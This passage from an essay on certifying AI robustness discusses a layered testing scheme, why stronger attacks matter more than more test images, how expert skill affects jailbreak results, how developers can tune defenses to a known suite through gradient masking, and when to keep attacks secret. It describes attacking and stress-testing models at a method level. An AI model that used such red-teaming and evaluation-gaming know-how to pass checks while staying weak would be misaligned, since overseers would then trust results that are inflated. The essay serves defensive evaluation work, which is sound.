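The approval expires after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the network or anything around it or if someone publishes an attack on a similar design. The software then goes through the gate, the checks and the stored attacks again, and the ministry pays for another tailored attack if the design has changed or new techniques have appeared.

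| Layer | What is repeatable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suite | The attack and, within a few tenths of a point, the result | Weaknesses hidden by masked gradients or unusual output rules |
| Checks on the attack | The checks and their pass marks | An attack that pursues the wrong goal, or a fault no check covers |
| Tailored attack | The budget, access, rules and scoring, but not the attack | Whatever this team didn't think of or had no time to try |
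| Stored attacks | The pictures exactly, the program nearly so | New weaknesses in a changed model |
| Expiry date | The rule for when approval ends | Attacks that someone discovers earlier and keeps secret |

### Why more test images don't help

A ministry that distrusts the first result might ask for more pictures. With $n$ pictures and a measured accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

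$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way with 1,000 pictures, 1 point with 10,000, and 0.3 points with 100,000.

But this is only the sampling error, which comes from using these 1,000 pictures instead of others like them. In the example, AutoAttack's result of 50% was at least 19 points too high because the attack was weak. Using 10,000 pictures would have reduced the margin to 1 point without correcting that error. The error can be larger in real cases. A tailored attack lowered DUCAT's AutoAttack score by 29 points. A weak attack also always makes the model look better than it is, while sampling error can push a result up or down. A tester with spare computing time should usually use it to strengthen the attack rather than to test more pictures.

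More pictures do help when a result is close to the required minimum. The final version of the invented software scored 47% with a margin of 3 points, so its accuracy under the same attack on all such pictures could be below the required 45%. The testers would need about 2,400 pictures to reduce the margin to 2 points. The contract should state in advance whether the measured figure or the lower end of the margin has to reach 45%.

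### Cost, scarce experts and differences between teams

Three person-months of expert work per product is expensive, and paperwork adds to the cost. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, 43% of the participants agreed that the Common Criteria's documentation requirements are prohibitive. The entry gate saves the most money. If eight companies compete for a contract and AutoAttack pushes five of their products well below the minimum, the ministry needs nine person-months of tailored attacks instead of 24. The ministry doesn't lose a good product this way, but it could if it also rejected products because a check on the attack failed.

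Experts may be harder to find than money. The same survey mentions a shortage of people who can carry out security evaluations, and few of those people will also know how to attack neural networks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent, and proposes automating it while keeping people in charge of strategy. Agents could already do much of the routine work in the example, such as running the checks and trying replacements for the cleaning step. Experts could then concentrate on defenses with unusual designs.

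The strongest objection is that the result depends on the team's skill. FAR.AI found that 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. A less capable team would have approved the first version of the invented software at 50%.

This is a problem mainly when a product passes, because anyone can check a successful attack by rerunning it. One remedy is to hire two teams that don't communicate and combine their results picture by picture. Another is to have every team first attack the same practice models, including one with a hidden flaw that the organizers know about. A team that misses the flaw shouldn't approve products. Neither guarantees that a good team will find every weakness, and hiring two teams doubles the cost.

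Even the same team can get different results when it tests a language model in different sessions, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest running the test several times to get a typical attack success rate. That rate is useful for comparing models, but if one success is enough to do serious damage, the testers should also report whether any run succeeded.

### Tuning to a known suite, and secret attacks

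Developers can tune a defense to a published suite without meaning to cheat. Suppose a company builds 40 versions of its defense, runs AutoAttack on each and keeps the one with the highest score. Some versions score well because they are robust and others because they mask gradients, and the company can't tell which from the score. The more versions it tries, the more likely it is to end up with one that only looks robust. MeanSparse shows that such defenses exist, since it raised the AutoAttack scores of networks while making them less robust.

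Testers could respond by keeping some attacks secret. FAR.AI said in its announcement that it deliberately held some back. Secrecy is most useful for stored prompts, because a developer can block known wording without making the model any more robust. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they rewrote published techniques instead of copying them.

Keeping attacks secret helps less for image classifiers, because AutoAttack computes new pictures for every model and developers have no fixed list to memorize. A secret attack that follows the same kind of gradient would probably also fail on a model with masked gradients. It would have to work differently, for example by using only the model's final answers or by transferring pictures from another network.

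Secret attacks also become less useful as developers learn about them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt the testers send. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing its results so that they could fix the weaknesses, but it now needs new attacks for the next round. A developer that can submit one version after another can also learn something about the attacks from the scores alone. Testers can slow this down by running the model on their own machines, limiting the number of submissions and replacing some of the attacks each year.

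Secrecy also makes a result harder to dispute, because a company that fails can't check whether a hidden attack stayed within the threat model. One attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for example, exceeded its own limit. The testers could show the company the successful attacks after the verdict, or let an independent referee rerun them, and then move those attacks to the public suite. Tailored attacks depend less on secrecy, because a developer can't tune a defense to an attack that nobody has designed yet.
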